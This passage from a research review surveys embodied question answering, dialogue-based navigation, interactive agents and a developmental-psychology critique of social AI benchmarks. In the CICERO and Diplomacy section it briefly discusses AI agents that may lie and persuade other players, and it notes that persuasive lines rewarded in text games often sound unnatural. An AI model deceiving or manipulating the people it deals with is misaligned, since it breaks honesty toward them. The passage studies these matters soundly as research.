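In their 2019 survey, Luketina and colleagues judged such tasks "very close to the instruction following setting", because agents chose from a limited set of short answers instead of composing a reply. If each answer is treated as a button, "What color is the car?" becomes "go to the car and press the button that matches its colour", and the policy π(a | s, g) needs only 172 extra actions, available at the end. The question still differs from an instruction because it leaves out a fact that the agent has to discover. But the agent can discover it by looking at the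 car and doesn't need to know anything about the person who asked.

### Cupboards, comparisons and teams

*IQA* (Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2017) made the search harder by hiding objects. In its task, called interactive question answering, an agent moves around a simulated kitchen and can open and close fridges, cupboards and microwaves. It has to say whether an object is present, how many there are, or whether one is in or on something else. The questions again come from templates, with a vocabulary of 70 words. For each question, the researchers arranged the objects in several ways to produce different answers, so that an agent could not benefit from knowing where apples usually are.

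Their agent also has a planner, trained by reinforcement learning, which chooses among 32 commands. Most of these send the agent somewhere, turn its camera, or open or close something. One command calls the answering module, and the episode then ends whether the answer is right or wrong. The agent therefore has more control over when it speaks than Das and colleagues' agent does, but it still speaks only once, at the end of the episode.

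In kitchens it had not seen before, the agent correctly answered 68% of questions about whether an object was present, 30% of counting questions and 59% of location questions. Guessing would give 50%, 25% and 50%. A small sample of people scored 90%, 80% and 90% with far fewer actions. Gordon and colleagues also tested a version with perfect object recognition and navigation. It scored 89% on presence questions, but only 50%, the same as guessing, when they gave the question to the answering module and withheld it from the planner. Without the question, the planner had nothing to indicate that it should open the fridge, so language did guide the search here.

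*Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses questions about two or three things at once, such as "Does the bathtub have same color as the sink in the bathroom?" The agent must find the bathtub, store its colour, find the sink and compare. Hand-written rules convert each question into these steps without error, so the network doesn't need to parse the question. The agent answered 54.4% of these yes-or-no questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 61.5% after it, while always answering "no" would have scored 53.3%.

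*Multi-Agent Embodied Question Answering in Interactive Environments*, by Tan, Xiang and colleagues, sent up to four agents into the kitchens that Gordon and colleagues had used. Using four agents instead of one cut the search from 195 actions to 72, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. But one central program decided where each agent should look, and all the agents stored what they saw in a shared memory. Every agent had access to the same information, so they had nothing to tell each other.

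### Answering without looking

Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, tested how well an agent could answer the original task's questions without entering the house or seeing any images of it. One method found the same question, or the most similar one, in the training data and gave its most common answer. Another averaged vectors for the words in the question and passed the result to a simple classifier.

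A year later, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (Wu, Jiang and Yang, 2019) compared the second method with the leading agents and with a simple new agent. The new agent used one small network to navigate and another to answer, and it learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by starting distance, and also includes Neural Modular Control, a later agent from Das and others that breaks the walk into subgoals.

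| Method | 10 actions away | 30 actions away | 50 actions away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall, no images | 17.2 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Most common answer to the nearest training question, no images | 48.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| Averaged question words, no images | 50.3 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| Planner and controller, with reinforcement learning | 50.2 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| Neural Modular Control, with reinforcement learning | 53.6 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
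| Simple agent of Wu and colleagues | 52.9 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

Agents beat the blindfolded method, which guesses without seeing the house, only when they started about a metre from the object. When they started 30 or 50 actions away, roughly 5 or 11 metres, the blindfolded method did better.

Guessing worked because answers in the dataset were predictable. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training set. That would have been harmless if the answers had varied enough from house to house, since the test houses were new. Das and colleagues had tried to ensure this with a measure called normalised entropy:

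H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of houses in which answer i is correct, and n is the number of answers. H is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all answers are equally common. They dropped questions with H below 0.5. This filter is weak, because a question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is correct in 89% of houses. Yu and colleagues later raised the threshold to 0.9, which limits the more common of two answers to about 68% of houses. On their questions, the methods that saw no images scored between 48 and 54%, close to chance.

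The images did contain useful evidence. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) gave the answering module the last five views on the correct path, so it did not depend on the navigator. It then scored 64.0%, compared with 48.8% from the question alone and 44.2% from the images alone. The agents' main trouble was reaching a useful view, and bad views seem to have made them abandon good guesses. In Gordon and colleagues' kitchens, where the answers were balanced, a model given only the question did no better than chance.

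Accuracy on the original task therefore measured knowledge of typical houses at least as much as the ability to explore one. Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers always report results with the language removed and with the vision removed. Wu and colleagues proposed also scoring how much closer the agent gets to the object. By that measure, the blindfolded method did no better than random movement, while their own agent ended 2.4 metres closer to the object when it started from the longest distance. This measure helps, but an agent can still walk up to the car and then guess the answer.

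The blindfold results also show a gap in the protocol. Someone who asks about the colour of a car usually expects the other person to have looked. The agent cannot say that it never found the car, because the list of possible answers contains only colours, rooms and objects. A lucky guess also earns the same 5 points as an answer based on observation.

### Open-ended answers

Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEQA*, replaced the templates and the fixed list. People wrote more than 1,600 questions about over 180 real places, and the agent may answer in any words. The right answer to "Where did I leave my paper bag?" is "Near two microwaves." In one part of the test the agent explores, and in the other it stays still and answers from a record of an earlier visit, as an assistant in smart glasses might. A language model grades the answers, and the paper reports that its grades agree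 closely with human judgement.

OpenAI's GPT-4V, the best model at the time, scored 48.5%, compared with 85.9% for people, according to *Meta's OpenEQA Benchmark for Embodied AI Finds Current Vision and Language Models*, an article on the site Hackster. Meta's *OpenEQA* (2024) describes the models as nearly "blind" on questions about space, because images barely improved their answers. Six years after Anand and colleagues' work, models still relied heavily on prior knowledge, but it now came from internet text rather than a skewed training set.

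Agents have since learned to make better use of what they see. On 184 of the questions that require exploration, *Hypothesis Graph Refinement* (2026) reports a score of 55.9, compared with 35.9 for the language model GPT-4o without images. Its agent predicts what lies beyond the explored area and corrects its memory when a prediction is wrong. *HIMM* (2026), which gives the agent separate memories for events and general knowledge, raised the score on the exploration part from 58.3 to 65.6%. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because some researchers use all of these questions and others use only the 184. Still, agents that explore now score at least 20 points higher than a model answering without images, whereas in 2018 exploring often lowered the score.

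People still do better than models on newer tests. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) includes a test in which models answer questions from recorded material. People scored 85.9 on it, and the best model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 57.7. In a second part, where models had to act, several smaller models answered a fair share of the questions correctly but completed almost none of the tasks.

*FAST-EQA* (2026) still uses multiple choice in two of the four sets of questions on which it tests its agent. The other two have open answers. *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) produced one of the multiple-choice sets by having a model write questions from images of a building, each with four possible answers. It told the model not to ask "why" or "how". *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) warns that an agent can still get a correct answer from the question's wording, the name of the room or the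 options offered. It therefore stores each question with the images that contain the evidence, so that researchers can check whether the agent saw them.

Open answers removed the limitation that Luketina and colleagues had pointed out in 2019, but they did not make the exchange much more social. Someone who asks "Where did I leave my paper bag?" presumably wants the bag back. The answer "Near two microwaves" helps a person who knows the kitchen, while a visitor might need directions. The grader judges whether the answer is correct, so the same answer gets the same score whoever is asking. An agent has no reason to work out what the asker knows, and the asker never replies "Which microwaves?" The definition of the task has hardly changed either. In *ASENA* (2026), the agent must explore, collect visual evidence and answer with as little movement as possible. Its nominal budget is 3√A steps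 in a scene of area A, or 30 steps for 100 square metres, with no allowance for conversation.

### Asking back

A few versions do give the user or the agent more to say. Wu and colleagues let the user prepare the agent for a new house by placing five unfamiliar objects in it, such as a mailbox and a tripod, and asking about their colours, which the user already knows. When starting from the longest distance, the agent ended 3.4 metres closer to its target after this warm-up, compared with 2.4 metres without it. The agent trained on the shortest path to each object, which a program computed, and not on the user's reactions. The questions therefore served as five extra lessons in finding the way.

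*EXCALIBUR* (2023) relaxes the order of moving and speaking. The agent explores, answers a series of questions, and may then return to the scene to check and improve its answers, which the original task did not allow. The designers still decide when each phase begins.

In other versions, the agent can ask for help. *Deep Learning for Embodied Vision Navigation* (2021) describes "Help, Anna!", in which an agent looking for an object can call on a simulated assistant when it gets lost and receive new instructions suited to its situation. The task is search rather than question answering, but the agent's request changes what it hears next. According to *ERQA-Plus* (2026), DialFRED combines question answering with household work and lets the agent ask for clarification, while NoisyEQA uses questions that are ambiguous or contain errors. Das and colleagues had filtered out these situations. *ERQA-Plus*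 also finds that most tests still score only the final answer. On such a test, an agent that asks "Which air conditioner?" gets no credit unless someone has programmed a partner that can reply.

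## Early attempts at richer conversation

Between about 2017 and 2022, several groups gave agents a partner who could reply, or at least collected conversations in which people replied to each other. Most had to simplify something else to do this, usually by limiting how freely the partner could react while the agent was learning.

### Conversations recorded during a task

Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, paired online workers to search photorealistic scans of houses. Both workers read a hint, such as "The goal room contains a plant". Each house had two to four objects of the kind named, so the hint alone never settled which room it meant. One worker, the Navigator, moved through the house and could stop to type a question. The other, the Oracle, shared the Navigator's view and could also watch an animation of the next five steps along the shortest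 route. A search has this form:

N₀ → Q₁ → A₁ → N₁ → … → Q_k → A_k → N_k

Each N is a stretch of walking, each Q is a question and each A is an answer. The Navigator decides when to talk here, whereas embodied question answering always had one question, one walk and one answer, in that order. *VISITRON* (2021), which used the same data, lists the Navigator's three choices at any moment as walking on, asking a question, or declaring that it has reached the goal.

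The 2,050 dialogues cost over $7,000 to collect and average about three exchanges each. They contain features that templated dialogues lack, such as repairs, which appeared in one dialogue in eight in a sample of 100. In one repair, an Oracle explained, "I meant for you to look over to the right not the left".

The agents that learned from these dialogues could only walk, which was one of the Navigator's three choices, so they never received an answer to a question of their own. Each agent received the object's name and the transcript up to some point, started where the human Navigator had stopped, and had to continue the search. It learned from routes taken by people and by a route planner, without reinforcement learning. In unfamiliar houses, the agent ended an average of 2.35 metres closer to the goal with the transcript and 1.90 metres closer with only the object's name, so the transcript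 helped a little. An agent moving at random ended 0.83 metres closer, and one that always took the shortest path to the end of the example route ended 9.76 metres closer.

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) moved from searching to housework. In each pair, the Commander knows the task and can look up where everything is but can't touch anything, while the Follower can act but doesn't know the task. They can type at any time and exchange about 14 messages per session. The twelve kinds of task range from watering a plant to preparing breakfast. The pairs completed 74% of 4,365 sessions, and 3,047 of the successful ones went into the dataset. Some failures came from awkward controls, lost connections or a partner who stopped responding.

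| Test in TEACh | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Learned Follower does the next part of a task, given the conversation and actions so far | 4–7 |
| The same, without the conversation | 4–6 |
| Learned Follower does a whole task, given the full transcript | under 1 |
| Two hand-written programs, one in each role, do a whole task | 24 |
| Two people do a whole task | 74 |

The first two rows overlap, so these Followers gained little from the conversation. The hand-written programs took about 150 hours to build, and they exchanged lists of actions and screen positions instead of English. They never completed four of the twelve tasks, including breakfast. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that when other researchers paired a learned Follower with a simple program that read out the next step, the Follower completed almost no tasks.

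The cost of human partners helps explain why these agents learned from transcripts. Padmakumar and colleagues spent $105,000, or about $24 for each session they collected. An agent in BabyAI needed more than two million attempts to learn to put one object next to another. At $24 an attempt, human partners for that one skill would have cost about $48 million.

In both datasets, the helper knows the answer and wants to give it, so the agent has to learn facts from the helper but has little reason to wonder what the helper believes. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022), a survey, describes a different kind of dataset, Talk the Walk, in which a guide has a map but doesn't know where the tourist is, so each must find out something the other knows. *DialNav* (2025) also used a guide who doesn't know everything, and collected 2,231 dialogues to show why conversation matters more in that case.

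### Learning both sides of an exchange

In the dialogue datasets, people played both roles and the agent then took over the navigation or household tasks. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, trained an agent at DeepMind to play both roles. The two players, a setter and a solver as in the later SIMA recordings, interact in the Playroom, a simulated set of rooms with toys and furniture. The setter receives a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looks around and turns the prompt into a request or a question for the solver. People played 610,608 of these short episodes and typed 320,144 different requests.

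The team wanted agents to learn by interacting with people but called this "presently impractical" because an untrained agent almost never does anything a person would approve of. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts to find one to reward. The agent also learns little from its failures. The information in a yes-or-no verdict can't exceed its entropy, the measure that Das and colleagues used to filter their questions. An agent that succeeds half the time can get up to 1 bit from each verdict. At one success in a thousand, the limit is 0.011 bits, about ninety times less. The team concluded that an agent should first imitate people until it is good enough for their verdicts to be informative.

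A programmed reward was no way out either, because nobody could write down in advance what makes an interaction useful. Abramson and colleagues used resemblance to human play instead. A second network, the discriminator, learned to estimate the probability D that a stretch of behaviour came from a person. The solver then received the reward

r = −ln(1 − D)

which rises as its behaviour looks more human. During this stage, one copy of the agent made requests and another tried to fulfil them. At first the requests were often impossible because the setter was still learning too, and the solver learned nothing from them. In half of the solver's training episodes, the team therefore replayed a human setter from the recordings.

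In tests with replayed human setters, judges passed 57% of the full system's attempts and 20% of attempts by an agent that had only copied recorded actions. With live human setters, the full system succeeded 59% of the time, while pairs of people succeeded in over 90% of episodes. When the agent played both roles, both sides did their part correctly in 40% of episodes.

The researchers sorted possible interactions into instructions, questions, play and dialogue, and worked only on the first two. A human setter spoke about once per episode. People could phrase a request however they liked, but most episodes still consisted of one request and one response, as in the last two sections. As setter, the agent had the new task of looking at a room and thinking of a request that made sense there.

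Two follow-ups made the episodes longer and added human judgement. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team recorded five-minute episodes with about four requests each. An agent that learned from these episodes by imitation succeeded 75% of the time with cooperative people, and sometimes asked clarifying questions.

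For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the team asked people to watch recordings and mark the moments when a player got closer to the goal or further from it. They collected 5.1 million marks. A network learned from these to give every moment x a score U(x), and the agent's reward was the change in that score:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

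Picking up the right fruit raises the score and picking up the wrong one lowers it. Agents trained this way reached about 92% of the human success rate in live tests. The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for tasks such as lifting or counting objects. These agents did well on those tasks but struggled when interacting with people, so the hand-written rewards had left out something people cared about.

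This was deep reinforcement learning with a reward based on human judgement, which is much closer to conversation than a reward for reaching a door. But during training, the human side of the exchange was again a recording. The team point out that a replayed setter can't answer a clarifying question. The agent could learn to ask one by copying people, but it couldn't find out whether asking helped. The team considered training with live people but judged it too difficult because most algorithms were unstable and needed a lot of data.

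### Characters in a text world

In text games, agents don't have to learn to see and move. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (Urbanek, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced LIGHT, a medieval fantasy world written almost entirely by online workers. It has 663 locations and 1,755 characters, from servants to trolls. Each character has a persona, a few sentences about who they are and what they want. The gravedigger, for example, is lonely and wishes for someone living to talk to. Workers then played pairs of characters in 10,777 conversations, taking strict turns. On each turn, a player could say one thing and do one thing.

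These players had personas but no assigned goals. *I love your chain mail!* (Prabhumoye, Li and colleagues, 2020) added a goal that made conversation easy to reward. Its agent can only speak, and it earns 1 point if its partner performs a particular action, such as picking up a weapon or smiling. The agent knows its partner's name but not their persona. In one episode, a guard had to get an archer to pick up a weapon. The guard said that the king kept his best weapons in this armoury and invited the archer to take a look, and the archer took one.

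The agent had one turn in some experiments and three in others. With three turns in familiar locations, the best version got its partner to perform the target game action 56% of the time, compared with 41% for a version that imitated human players. Random lines worked 35% of the time, so the partner would often have done it anyway. Prabhumoye and colleagues chose each goal from the actions the partner's character took when people played the same scene. The agent was therefore mostly nudging its partner towards a plausible action, which is easier than changing someone's mind.

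In *How to Motivate Your Dragon*, Ammanabrolu, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) let the agent both speak and act, and gave it motives. For instance, a dragon wants to recover a stolen egg and punish the knight who has it. The dragon can take the egg or talk the knight into handing it over, and earns 1 point for reaching the goal. A separate network, called the Dungeon Master, gives smaller rewards for natural speech. Half of these are for lines that a human player had used in the same quest, and half are for lines that the network ranks among the most likely at that point.

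| What the agent may do | Goal reached (%) |
|---|---|
| Speak and act | 42 |
| Act only | 47–48 |
| Speak only, with rewards for natural speech | 4 |
| Speak only, without those rewards | 5–7 |
| Human players, speaking and acting | 60 |

Agents reached their goals more often when they couldn't talk. Grabbing the egg is easier than persuading the knight, and an agent can't act on a turn it spends talking. Removing the reward for natural speech made persuasion slightly more successful. Ammanabrolu and colleagues inferred that the lines that persuade a partner often don't sound natural.

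The agent also didn't decide when to talk. A preset rule made it act once after every few lines of dialogue, at a rate taken from human play. The partner could respond but had no motive of its own, so the knight had no reason to want the egg.

### When both sides learn

In both LIGHT experiments, the partner was a network that the researchers had trained on human conversations and then frozen, so that it responded but never learned. With a partner in the room, the chances of reaching each next state depend partly on the partner:

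P(s′ | s, a) = Σ π_partner(b | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The agent says or does a, the partner responds with b, and T describes how the world changes next. The sum runs over all the partner's possible responses. If the partner is learning, π_partner changes during training and P changes with it. A remark that worked earlier in training may fail later, which makes the agent's estimate of the remark's value out of date. The Playroom's impossible requests show a related problem, in which one learner's early mistakes gave the other nothing useful to learn from.

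Prabhumoye and colleagues froze the partner mainly to prevent language drift, in which two agents that train by talking to each other may gradually give English words new meanings or stop producing recognisable English. If their reward depends only on the result, nothing prevents this as long as they still understand each other. A frozen partner still responds to words as people in its training data did, so the agent has to use them in roughly the same way. As a further precaution, the researchers only let the agent choose a topic or pick from lines that people had written. Even with these restrictions, three-turn training took about five weeks on eight machines.

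Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, studied agents that developed their own language instead of using English. The agents learned together in a shared simulated world and could send each other abstract symbols that had no meaning at the start. They came to use the symbols with a consistent vocabulary and a basic syntax because doing so helped them achieve their goals. When they had no symbols, they pointed at things or guided one another instead.

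In this line of work, the designers provided the symbols, but the agents had to settle what each one meant. The resulting languages were simple, probably because the agents had so little to talk about. For example, if an agent can only ask another to go to or look at one of three landmarks, there are six possible messages, and five symbols can express them all, one for each landmark and one for each verb. A word for "yesterday" or "please" would earn no extra reward. The language also only had to work among agents that had learned it together, so a person would have to learn it before joining in.

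Negotiation gives agents more to talk about, because their goals differ. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two agents divide up hats, balls and books in English. Each item is worth a different amount to each agent, and an agent's reward depends on the items it gets. This reward is easy to compute, so nobody has to judge whether the conversation was good. Lewis and colleagues first trained agents to imitate human negotiators, then trained them to get better deals, and found that the second stage improved their results considerably.

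An agent's score for a deal is the same whether or not its sentences are English. If both agents are learning, they could come to ask for three balls by repeating "ball" three times, and the reward would not discourage it. Lewis and colleagues listed more varied speech "without diverging from human language" among the problems still to solve. Training on human conversations moves an agent's language towards English, while training on the deal rewards any wording that gets the items. Keeping the partner fixed reduces this conflict, but the agent then learns to negotiate with a partner whose tactics never change.

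### Diplomacy with people

CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, is the strongest early example of a learning agent using language in a complex social setting. It plays *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private. They can form alliances and promise support, but they can also lie and break their promises. CICERO therefore has to work out the aims of several human players at once, each of whom might have a reason to deceive it.

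According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), CICERO reached human-level play by combining a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with planning algorithms, after extensive training on records of human play. The planning algorithms choose its actions, and its messages are tied to those plans. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, says in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generally would not lie about what it was doing, and that it had a good strategic reason not to.

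This design avoids most of the difficulties in the earlier work. The English came from human records, and Diplomacy has a winner, so nobody had to define good conversation to measure success. Winning is an imperfect measure, though, because a player can win by moving well even if its messages persuade nobody.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested how much of CICERO's success came from talking. They ran two dozen games with people and CICERO, which took over 200 hours of human play. They also converted the messages into a notation that records who is to do what to whom, to separate tactical talk from general language. CICERO consistently outplayed people, but its communication with them remained limited because it had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO relied mainly on strategy.

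Another Meta system makes this more plausible, since it evidently achieved a lot through strategic skill alone. Diplodocus, also from 2022, played a version of the game without conversation. Zijlstra says it greatly raised the standard of play in that version, using ideas that experienced players would usually avoid, such as building up Germany as a naval power.

CICERO still showed that a program could play at a human level while negotiating in English with several people who had their own hidden aims. None of the other systems here came close. CICERO is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning teaches an agent to converse, since its language came from human examples and most of its advantage seems to have come from its moves. Its setting was also complex but unvarying, like poker, with the same rules in every game about who may talk and when.

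The table compares these settings using the five questions about partners and protocols. It describes what the agents faced, which was often simpler than what the people in their training data had done.

| Setting | Partners | Who speaks, and when | Partner responds? | Beliefs or aims to infer? | Protocol to discover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | One voice, often with no body | One sentence at the start | No | No | No |
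| Embodied question answering | One voice with no body | One question at the start, one answer at the end | No | No | No |
| Dialogue navigation and TEACh | One helper, in a transcript | The conversation is already over | No | Only facts about the place or task | No |
| Playroom | One setter: a recording or another agent in training, a person in tests | Setter makes a request, solver acts or answers | Barely in training, yes in tests | What an ambiguous request means | No |
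| LIGHT | One frozen network playing a character | Fixed turns or a preset mix of talk and action | Yes, but it never learns | A hidden persona, but no goal of its own | No |
| Invented languages | Other learning agents | Agents send symbols as they act | Yes | What the others mean by their symbols | Only the meanings |
| Negotiation over items | One other agent | Both sides, until they finish | Yes | What each item is worth to the other | No |
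| CICERO | Several people | Any player, before each round of moves | Yes | Yes, including hidden plans and lies | No |

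## The objection from developmental psychology

In 2021 Kovač and colleagues, four researchers at the French institute Inria and at Microsoft Research, argued that the social interactions in most of the research described so far were too simple, given what psychologists know about how children develop. Their argument draws on four psychologists who disagree about how much a child needs other people.

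### How children learn from other people

Jean Piaget saw the child as a "little scientist" who works largely alone, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A baby who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair to see what happens fits this picture. Piaget accepted that other people can help, but he thought a child's mind matures mainly through the child's own exploration. Most deep reinforcement learning agents learn in a similar way, by acting on objects and seeing what follows.

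Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s, thought many mental abilities begin as something people do together. For example, children first count aloud with an adult's help, and only later count in their heads. If Vygotsky was right, a lack of social experience could hold back a learner's thinking in general as well as its conversation.

To study these shared activities, Jerome Bruner observed a mother and her son reading picture books during the boy's second year. She would say "Look!", ask "What's that?", wait for him to respond, and then say something like "Yes, a fish!" Bruner's pragmatic frame is a recurring pattern of interaction, like this one or peek-a-boo, that gives words and gestures their role. *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction* (Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues, 2016) explains why such a routine helps a child learn. Because nearly everything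 in it stays the same, the boy can tell that the name is the new part and that it belongs to the picture his mother is pointing at.

The mother also made the game harder as he improved. At first she accepted any babble, then only babble roughly the length of a word, and then only real words. Once he knew the answer was "fishy", she asked what the fish was doing. Psychologists call this kind of temporary help scaffolding. *The SocialAI school* (2024), a later paper from the Inria group, gives the example of an adult helping a child build a pyramid of blocks. The adult first builds it in front of the child, later only hands over the blocks, and finally only offers encouragement.

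Michael Tomasello studies the abilities that let children take part in such activities. One is joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is doing so. It appears at around nine months. Suppose a child and an adult are looking for a ball and the adult points to a cupboard. The child can work out that the ball may be inside, because both know they are looking for it. If they were putting away plates, the same gesture would mean something else. Another ability is role reversal. When an adult tickles a child's arm, the child may tickle the adult's arm in return, having learned the adult's role while playing its own.

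### Robots with fixed routines

Vollmer and colleagues analysed 15 approaches in which a person teaches a robot actions or words, to see how far robots had come in using pragmatic frames. Seven approaches used one frame and seven used two. The
 AIBO naming game used three, because the teacher could name an object, ask the robot what the object was called, or suggest a name that the robot would confirm or correct. The extra frames mostly let a robot perform what it had learned or let the teacher correct it.

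None of the robots learned a new frame, though one learned part of a frame by working out which of its user's signals meant "right" and which meant "wrong". The robots' designers wrote all the other rules in advance, as BabyAI's designers did for its agents.

One of the robots learned to carry a spoon from a plate of mashed potato to a doll's mouth while a person guided its arm. The experimenter signalled the start and end of each demonstration. The programmers had also built in the assumption that the arm's path relative to the plate and the mouth was what mattered. Without this help, the robot would have had to consider so many interpretations of the movement that learning would have been very slow. But the same assumption prevented a teacher from showing it how to grip the spoon, or from demonstrating a mistake to avoid.

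Vollmer and colleagues say their review is not comprehensive. They chose papers to cover different learning methods, and several were not mainly about interaction. Their counts therefore show that rigid frames were common in several kinds of robot learning, but do not reliably estimate how common they were.

### Natural language and the missing skills

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer co-wrote both the 2016 review and the 2021 argument, which makes a similar complaint about deep reinforcement learning. Kovač and colleagues thought that researchers who judged the naturalness of language by its vocabulary and grammar overlooked who was speaking and why.

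An earlier version, *SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), points out that a remark can change meaning if the listener knows that the speaker is a liar. An example is a guide saying "go to the red door" to an agent that has to find the right door out of four.

- If the guide is honest, the red door is certainly right.
- If the guide always names a wrong door at random, the red door is certainly wrong, and each of the others has a 1/3 chance.
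- If the guide is equally likely to be honest or a liar, the red door has a 1/2 chance and each of the others has 1/6.

The words are the same in every case, so the agent has to judge the guide as well.

Kovač and colleagues named three skills they thought research had neglected. The first is choosing when to speak, look or move, which they call "intertwined multimodality". Someone who has lost their keys, for example, has to decide whether to search the kitchen or ask a flatmate. In embodied question answering, the order of actions is fixed, so the agent never makes this decision.

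Another social ability is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. Psychologists first studied it systematically in primates, in the 1970s, and then in children. In the best-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the basket" has kept Sally's belief separate from the facts. Answering such questions correctly is called literal theory of mind, while using an understanding of others' minds to act well, for instance by telling Sally that the marble has moved, is called functional theory of mind. Kovač and colleagues also count recognising liars and imitating other people's goals as theory of mind. An example of the latter is cutting onions after watching someone do it, even with a different technique.

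The last skill is handling pragmatic frames. An agent should be able to learn a frame by taking part in it, tell one frame from another, and notice when the frame changes, as people do when they chat during a football match. It should also be able to switch roles. If someone opens a door to let the agent out of a room, the agent should need little or no extra training to open the door for someone else.

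This last skill matters because the usual psychological tests of theory of mind leave out participation. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) criticises the tradition that grew out of the false-belief test for assuming that people achieve understanding by observation alone. The child in that test watches Sally but never talks to her, whereas Bruner's boy learned the book-reading game by playing it.

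Kovač and colleagues also argued that dealing with people differs from handling even complicated objects. Anyone can walk on a flat floor, but a stranger may give directions only to someone who asks politely. They concluded that, compared with learning to handle objects, learning to deal with people "most likely requires drastically different methods," such as networks with a built-in tendency to model other minds. The complaint about tasks doesn't depend on this prediction about algorithms, because the tasks could be too simple even if existing algorithms would do well on richer ones.

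### Three claims that need different evidence

The objection could be a claim about tests, training, or what any agent needs to become socially competent, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tasks do not measure social competence | Agents that ignore who their partner is and what they want score as well as agents that don't | Agents that ignore these things score clearly worse |
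| Agents trained on those tasks do not acquire it | They fail new social tests that similar agents pass after training with varied partners | They pass those tests without such training |
| No agent can acquire it without diverse social interaction | Other kinds of training keep failing, and adding interaction closes the gap | One agent acquires it in another way |

The claim about measurement is the easiest to support, and it doesn't depend on child psychology. The task in BabyAI would be the same if a printed sign gave the instructions, so a high score can't show that an agent understands speakers. For a task meant to be social, researchers can hide what the partner says and does and check whether the score falls. Kovač and colleagues included a control like this in their experiments. The claim is less convincing for *Diplomacy*, where players have hidden aims, although even there CICERO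 seems to have won mainly through strategy.

A defender of the simple tasks could reply that nobody designed them to measure social competence, and that scientists isolate causes by simplifying. Kovač and colleagues also simplify a great deal. Their agents act in a room of 8 by 8 squares, speak in templated language and meet partners whose behaviour is programmed by hand. They chose this setup to vary the social situation without needing too much computing time. Their disagreement with the designers of BabyAI is therefore about what to hold constant.

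A scripted partner only follows rules that imitate having beliefs, so an agent might learn those rules and still struggle to interact with a person. Kovač and colleagues wanted later versions to have partners that adapt to the agent, and frames that the participants negotiate. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that in persuasion, a causal understanding of other people's mental states mattered less as the setting became more natural. Controlled experiments can show that an ability exists, but researchers also need natural settings to find out how much people rely on it.

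The claim about training is harder to establish. Instruction-following tasks don't reward agents for working out what a speaker believes, so there is good reason to expect that they won't learn to. But a fair test would involve training one agent on the usual tasks and a similar agent with varied partners, then putting both in social situations that neither has seen. If both failed, the algorithm might be at fault. Kovač and colleagues trained their agents directly on social tasks. Their results, described in the next section, bear on whether a standard algorithm can learn from scripted partners, but provide little evidence about what instruction following fails to teach.

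The comparison with children is weakest as support for the strongest claim, that social interaction is necessary for any agent. Even if children need other people to develop, machines might not. *The SocialAI school* concedes this with an analogy. People rely on tracking several moving objects when they drive, and AI researchers adopted object tracking as a goal of its own, but a self-driving car might skip this step or track objects quite differently from people. Similarly, a program might learn to play Pictionary without working out what its partner intends it to think.

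Even with this concession, developmental psychology can suggest which abilities are worth studying. *The SocialAI school* also argues that agents that learn from people will probably need the same core abilities that people need. But agents could need these abilities without having to acquire them as children do, and studies of children can't show that there is no other way to acquire them.

### Whether text can replace a partner

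Bisk and colleagues had come closer to claiming necessity a year earlier. They wrote that you can't learn language from the radio, from a television, or by yourself. The radio stands for internet text, and a system that can succeed without perception has not moved beyond it. A system has not moved beyond the television if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. A learner counts as social only if it has to cooperate with a human to reach its goals.

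Under these rules, the grid worlds of Kovač and colleagues are not social, because the agent's partners are programs. They don't count as embodied either, because someone could list everything that can happen in them. Both groups want language research to become more social, but Bisk and colleagues insist on real people, while Kovač and colleagues accept scripted partners so that they can study more kinds of interaction.

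Bisk and colleagues insist that learning language requires interacting with people because much of a word's meaning lies in its effect on them. A toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns the force of the words from how others react. "Don't be a fool!" may amuse one person and hurt another who once struggled at school. They doubt that text teaches a model about the people behind it, because they think keeping track of someone's beliefs would rarely improve the model's predictions enough to be worth learning.

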